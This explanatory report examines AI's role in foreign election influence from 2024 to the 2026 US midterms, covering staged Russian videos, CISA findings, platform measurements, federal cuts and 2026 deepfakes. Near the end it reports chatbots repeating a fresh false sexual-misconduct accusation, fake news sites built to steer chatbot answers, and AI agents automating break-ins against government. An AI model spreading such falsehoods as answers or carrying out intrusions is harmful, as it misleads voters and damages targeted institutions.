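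The hit-and-run video is the clearest case. It "used an on-screen actor," according to Microsoft findings quoted by Defense One (2024), and its makers published it on the website of a nonexistent San Francisco television station. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network creates fake content to smear Harris campaign* reported that posts citing the story drew millions of views.

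Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, told Tuquero that he saw no "tell-tale signs of AI-generation" in the Pennsylvania video and suspected it was "simply staged." Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo said he knew of no public AI model that could produce such believable hand movements. Lyu's reasoning was sound in October 2024, but it depended on the limits of the models available then.

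The evidence about the Georgia video is less direct. CBS News reported that Fulton County had no registered voter with the name on a driver's license shown in the video. That undermines the video's story but doesn't show how it was made. Linvill told Michigan Public (2024) that he was suspicious as soon as he saw the video's "style and production value." That fits a network known for staged scenes, but this is an inference from the network's habits.

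The hit-and-run and Pennsylvania videos were filmed performances, and the Georgia one probably was too. Some later reviews have classified these videos as deepfakes, but a filmed performance is not synthetic media, even if everything the performer says is false.

### AI that viewers would not see

The staged videos support the "accelerant" judgment in one respect, because they show that Russian actors could attack a candidate, invent election fraud and reach large audiences without a deepfake. They needed performers, props and people willing to share the videos. In one case, a Russian agent in Australia paid an unwitting influencer in Massachusetts $100 to post an election-fraud video, according to a CNN investigation cited in the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network produces videos falsely depicting 2024 election fraud*.

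But the videos are a poor guide to how much AI Russia used overall. The joint statements covered fakes that officials could attribute and thought worth exposing, which may not be typical. Even a video shot entirely with a camera could have had an AI-drafted script, or appeared beside an AI-written article that fake accounts then shared. In July, CyberScoop had named CopyCop, the network that staged the videos, among the Russian groups increasingly using generative AI, so it was apparently using AI for other work.

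The bot farm shows how easily such uses can escape notice. Its sample posts were mainly videos of Putin, and checking them for deepfakes would have missed the AI, which was in the software that created the accounts. Translation is even harder to trace, because a fluent English post could come from a language model or a competent human translator. It is therefore unclear how much work AI saved Russian operators in 2024.

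Deciding between these would require records of how many people the operators employed and how much they produced before and after adopting AI. ODNI published no such comparison. AI companies can see some of this activity in their own records, and an ODNI official said the agencies were talking to them about tools "that could be used across the lifecycle of a foreign influence campaign."

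## The finding of no material impact and how it has held up

On election night, CISA adviser Cait Conley told reporters that generative AI had made it easier to use hacking tools and run disinformation campaigns, and had increased the scale and sophistication of foreign influence activity. But she said it had not created new security concerns and was not a "game-changer" for election security (Livesay, 2024, *CISA’s Conley*). Her finding was essentially what the January fact sheet had forecast.

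The better-known statement came the next day, November 6, when Jen Easterly announced that CISA knew of no malicious activity with "a material impact on the security or integrity of our election infrastructure," according to CISA (2024). Her statement does not mention AI. It refers to malicious actors trying to "influence our election" but does not assess whether they changed anyone's mind.

### What counted as material

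Easterly's statement did not define "material," but the incidents CISA already knew about give some idea of the threshold. The day before the election, she listed minor attacks that flooded websites with traffic, the destruction of some ballots and drop boxes, and threats against officials. Bomb threats then disrupted polling places in several states, and two Georgia counties extended their voting hours. When reporters pressed her, Easterly acknowledged that the threats had delayed voting and counting in some places, but said officials had procedures for such disruptions, according to TechTarget's *CISA on 2024 election security* (2024). The finding therefore meant that incidents had occurred but election offices had coped with them.

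Easterly's finding also covered only election infrastructure, which does not include campaigns. R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* noted that Iranian hackers had stolen documents from Trump's campaign using spearphishing and other familiar techniques. That theft, the New Hampshire robocall and Russia's staged videos did not contradict her finding.

CISA made the finding a day after the polls closed, before states had certified their results. Easterly told reporters that the agency might issue further statements after a fuller assessment. Such an early finding is reasonably good evidence that nobody had visibly disrupted the vote, but weaker evidence that nobody had secretly copied data from an election office.

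Intelligence officials had declined to discuss the impact of foreign operations, so their agencies did not address whether those operations changed voters' opinions. Most of the evidence on the effects of AI content in 2024 comes from technology companies and academics.

### How much AI content outsiders found

Tuquero collected several of these measurements in December 2024.

| Source | Finding | What it could miss |
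|---|---|---|
| Meta | AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of fact-checked misinformation | Posts nobody fact-checked, AI that fact-checkers did not recognize, and other companies' platforms |
| Purdue University's database of political deepfakes | Satire was the most common purpose, followed by harming someone's reputation and entertainment | How many people saw each deepfake, or mistook satire for fact |
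| A study co-written by Herbert Chang of Dartmouth College | AI-generated images spread less than traditional memes, though AI memes could also go viral | Whether any of the images changed people's views |
| OpenAI and Meta | Their tools rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for images of leading politicians | Requests that succeeded, and images people made with other tools |

Meta's figure is the most useful because it compares AI with other kinds of misinformation. But Meta has an interest in a low number, and the figure covers elections around the world, not just the US, and leaves out X, where several of the Russian videos spread. Still, only a very large error would change the conclusion. Fact-checkers would have had to miss about nine out of every ten AI items for AI content to have made up a tenth of the misinformation they examined.

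The campaign's biggest false stories are further evidence of this. Bruce Schneier of the Harvard Kennedy School told Tuquero that AI did not drive the rumor that Haitian immigrants were eating pets in Ohio, or the falsehoods about federal hurricane relief. Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, spread the pet rumor, and AI images of it followed. The images gave people more ways to repeat an already popular claim, a small but clear example of amplification.

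There is less evidence about cyberattacks. The R Street Institute reported that Cloudflare, an internet security company, recorded many more attempts to overwhelm election-related websites with traffic than in 2020, although the sites stayed online. CISA had warned that AI could strengthen such attacks. But attackers could flood websites long before generative AI existed, so the increase doesn't show that they used it.

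### Effects on trust

These measurements could all be right and still miss a gradual loss of trust. The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* acknowledges that no one has identified a direct, measurable effect on an election's outcome. But it argues that fakes make people less sure what is true, and that politicians can exploit this by dismissing real evidence as fake, which is known as the "liar's dividend."

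In 2024, Trump falsely said that a crowd of Harris supporters was AI-generated. Mark Robinson, North Carolina's lieutenant governor, blamed AI after CNN reported that he had made offensive comments on a pornography forum. A count of deepfakes would miss both cases because neither man used one.

However, the share of voters who thought the election was run well rose from 59% in 2020 to 88% in 2024, according to polling reported by the R Street Institute. Most of the improvement came from Republicans, whose candidate lost in 2020 and won in 2024. A swing that large could easily hide a loss of two or three points caused by AI. The poll is good evidence against a collapse in trust, but it can't rule out slow erosion. The Brennan Center doesn't measure that erosion either, so its argument is plausible but unproven.

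### Had officials exaggerated the danger?

Some critics thought the calm election showed the warnings had been exaggerated. MRC Free Speech America (2024), a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as online censorship, accused Easterly of playing up the threat from online speech and then admitting the election had been secure.

The accusation was about disinformation in general, and it conflates two claims. Easterly said that foreign adversaries were spreading falsehoods and that election systems were secure. Both can be true, and she had said both before the vote. The accusation is especially weak against CISA's advice on AI, because the agency had predicted that AI would probably not introduce new risks. It applies better to the outside experts and commentators who had expected huge amounts of AI misinformation.

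Others replied that the harm was small because people had prepared. Daniel Schiff, who helped build the Purdue database, told Tuquero that attention from officials, researchers and the public "did matter," and that detection tools, awareness campaigns and bans had all helped. The R Street Institute also credited public awareness and technology companies' restrictions.

A quiet election could mean that the preparations worked or that the threat was small to begin with. Comparing places that prepared differently would help show which. Twenty states had laws restricting deceptive AI in election messages by the end of 2024, but the R Street Institute found no clear evidence that unlabeled deepfakes were rarer in those states, and no documented case of enforcement. Companies' restrictions on their AI tools blocked many requests, but PolitiFact easily got Meta's tool to make images that could have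 supported the pet rumor.

The fake ballot video from Bucks County, Pennsylvania, is better evidence that preparation helped, since local officials exposed it within hours. The video was almost certainly staged rather than generated with AI, which suggests that the useful preparation was mostly not specific to AI.

### The cuts of 2025

The federal government did much less of this preparation before the 2026 midterms. The Trump administration cut about 1,000 jobs at CISA and $10 million from two cybersecurity programs, one of which helped state and local election officials, according to Fortune's *Federal cyber agency unveils midterm plan with 40 days to go* (2026). PBS's *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away* reported that CISA lost about a third of its workforce and that the FBI and ODNI also lost election security staff. CISA also reportedly stopped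 funding activities that supported the Election Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which was set up to share threat information among election offices.

States had to find replacements. Minnesota's secretary of state expected to spend about $250,000 on private penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Several secretaries of state told the Associated Press that CISA had not offered such tests or live tabletop exercises before the midterms. Maine's secretary of state, Shenna Bellows, called communication with the agency "sporadic and irregular."

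Intelligence officials were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence efforts, but their channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016, according to CNN reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). Federal cooperation with industry had also weakened (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*). But two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, said their access had improved under the new intelligence chief, Jay Clayton (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*).

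The cuts also make 2026 harder to compare with 2024. A lack of reported attacks is less reassuring when fewer federal staff are looking for attacks and fewer offices hear from those staff.

### CISA's plan and the October alerts

On September 24, 2026, 40 days before the midterms, CISA released a 13-page election security plan that the Homeland Security secretary had promised by mid-August. Nevada's secretary of state, Cisco Aguilar, called it a "nice effort" for something that arrived five weeks before an election.

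CISA's election security plan for the 2026 midterms listed the main threats as unpatched software, breaches of voter registration databases, insiders and physical threats. *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (Coker, 2026) summarized the plan's cybersecurity sections in detail without mentioning AI. That is a striking change of emphasis from January 2024, when CISA devoted a whole fact sheet to AI. The change may not have made much practical difference, because the plan still recommended phishing-resistant login and network monitoring, which work whether or not the attacker uses AI.

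The plan also reported that attackers had tried to breach voter registration databases in all 50 states and had succeeded in at least 20 over the previous decade. An intruder can copy records without changing them, so a breach need not stop anyone from voting. Officials could therefore report that an election was secure, with no "material" impact, even if some databases had been breached.

In a joint alert in October, the FBI and CISA warned that criminals could use AI to steal passwords from election administrators, candidates and voters by writing convincing emails and texts that seemed to come from election authorities or campaigns, according to EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026). The alert used the term "super intelligence," which the administration had adopted in place of "artificial intelligence," and did not mean a system more capable than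 humans.

A separate FBI alert on October 15, *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026), covered financial fraud. In one scheme, scammers text people that they are not registered to vote and include a link to a fake registration page that collects personal details. The FBI warned that AI-generated voices, images and messages made election scams harder to detect. Like the 2024 guidance, the October warnings described familiar tricks that AI could make more convincing.

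### Celebrity deepfakes and the Talarico video

Russian influence actors used AI more visibly in 2026 than in 2024. In early September, Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian accounts, reported AI-generated videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and other celebrities seemed to urge Americans not to vote for Democrats. The project attributed the videos to Matryoshka, a Russian bot network that posted them on X under the logos of real news organizations, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans* (2026).

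The network's posts probably reached far fewer people than their view counts suggested. Meduza reported that Bloomberg had found Russian bots inflating the numbers. A clip could gain up to 200,000 views in its first hour and then none, with almost no likes or reposts, a pattern real viewers would not produce. The fakes were cheap to make and hardly anyone seems to have shared them, much as ODNI officials had described in September 2024.

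Another video, probably made with AI, drew more views. It appeared on October 20, the day after early voting opened in Texas, and falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual misconduct. It had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by Jessica Brandt, a former director of ODNI's influence center. Meduza reported that NBC News put the views of one post at more than 1.3 million. These numbers may also include fake views.

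Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, the network that had hired actors for its 2024 videos and spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz. The network still invented a scandal, presented a supposed witness and released the story close to the vote. A synthetic witness removes the need to find an actor, but the 2024 videos had also reached millions of people, so it is not clear that AI made the operation more effective.

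Almost a day after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false accusation to people who asked about it, according to tests by NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. This is harder to describe as mere acceleration. Brandt explained that a chatbot is most likely to repeat a false claim when it is new and no reliable source has yet rebutted it. She added that Storm-1516 might have benefited by accident, and that search engines had returned Russian propaganda for similar reasons before. But a chatbot gives the claim as an answer, which may carry more authority than a link.

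Someone was apparently trying to exploit this. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) described a network of fake local news sites across 14 states that researchers thought was designed to make chatbots favor certain candidates. The audience may still have been small, since only 8% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. However, people can also see AI answers in ordinary search results.

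### ODNI's three conditions in 2026

In September 2024, an ODNI official said foreign actors were behind in getting around restrictions on AI tools, in building sophisticated models and in distributing content strategically.

By October 2026, foreign operatives could clearly evade some restrictions on AI tools, at least for a while. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) recounted OpenAI's report that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles, and had placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. OpenAI eventually detected and stopped the operation. Ahmed also found that most of the popular chatbots that Brennan Center colleagues tested that year could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves,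 so a voter who asked a chatbot whether a clip was real could get a wrong answer.

None of these operations shows that Russia or Iran had built an advanced model. The Iranian case suggests they may not have needed one, because a commercial chatbot wrote articles good enough for editors to publish. ODNI's second condition now looks less important than it did in 2024.

Distribution was uneven. Matryoshka's celebrity videos seem to have failed, but the Talarico video spread widely, and Iran's articles appeared in real publications, where readers had more reason to trust them. The claim that foreign actors lagged in all three areas now needs qualification. ODNI's broader judgment that AI had accelerated influence operations without revolutionizing them still fits most of what those actors did.

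Much of the public evidence about 2026 came from companies and independent researchers. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) relied on their threat reports. The public knew of the findings of a classified intelligence report through Warner and Himes, two lawmakers from the same party. They said the report found that Russia was using AI tools to discredit candidates and undermine trust in the election, but found no proven Russian attempts to hack election systems or campaign networks.

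### Automated attacks after the vote

Early commentary after the November 3 vote did not settle how much AI had mattered. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarized a meeting of researchers held days before Election Day, so its findings could not account for the vote. The researchers mostly discussed whether chatbots gave voters accurate information and whether election offices had the staff and contacts to deal with AI companies.

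The clearest new evidence of AI in cyberattacks concerned government in general, not just elections. On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned that attackers had been using AI agents since at least October to automate several stages of a break-in, from finding weak points to stealing data. The agents made decisions quickly, rewrote failed requests and used passwords or other credentials as soon as they found them. Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, including some on state and local governments (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

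The FBI did not name the agencies the attackers targeted, so it is unclear whether they included election offices. Each stage of these break-ins was familiar, and in that sense CISA's 2024 forecast still applied. But an AI-written email works only if someone falls for it, whereas an agent that finds an unpatched server can keep trying different ways in without deceiving anyone. Calling staff back on a known number does not stop that, so prompt software updates and limits on what each account can reach matter more.
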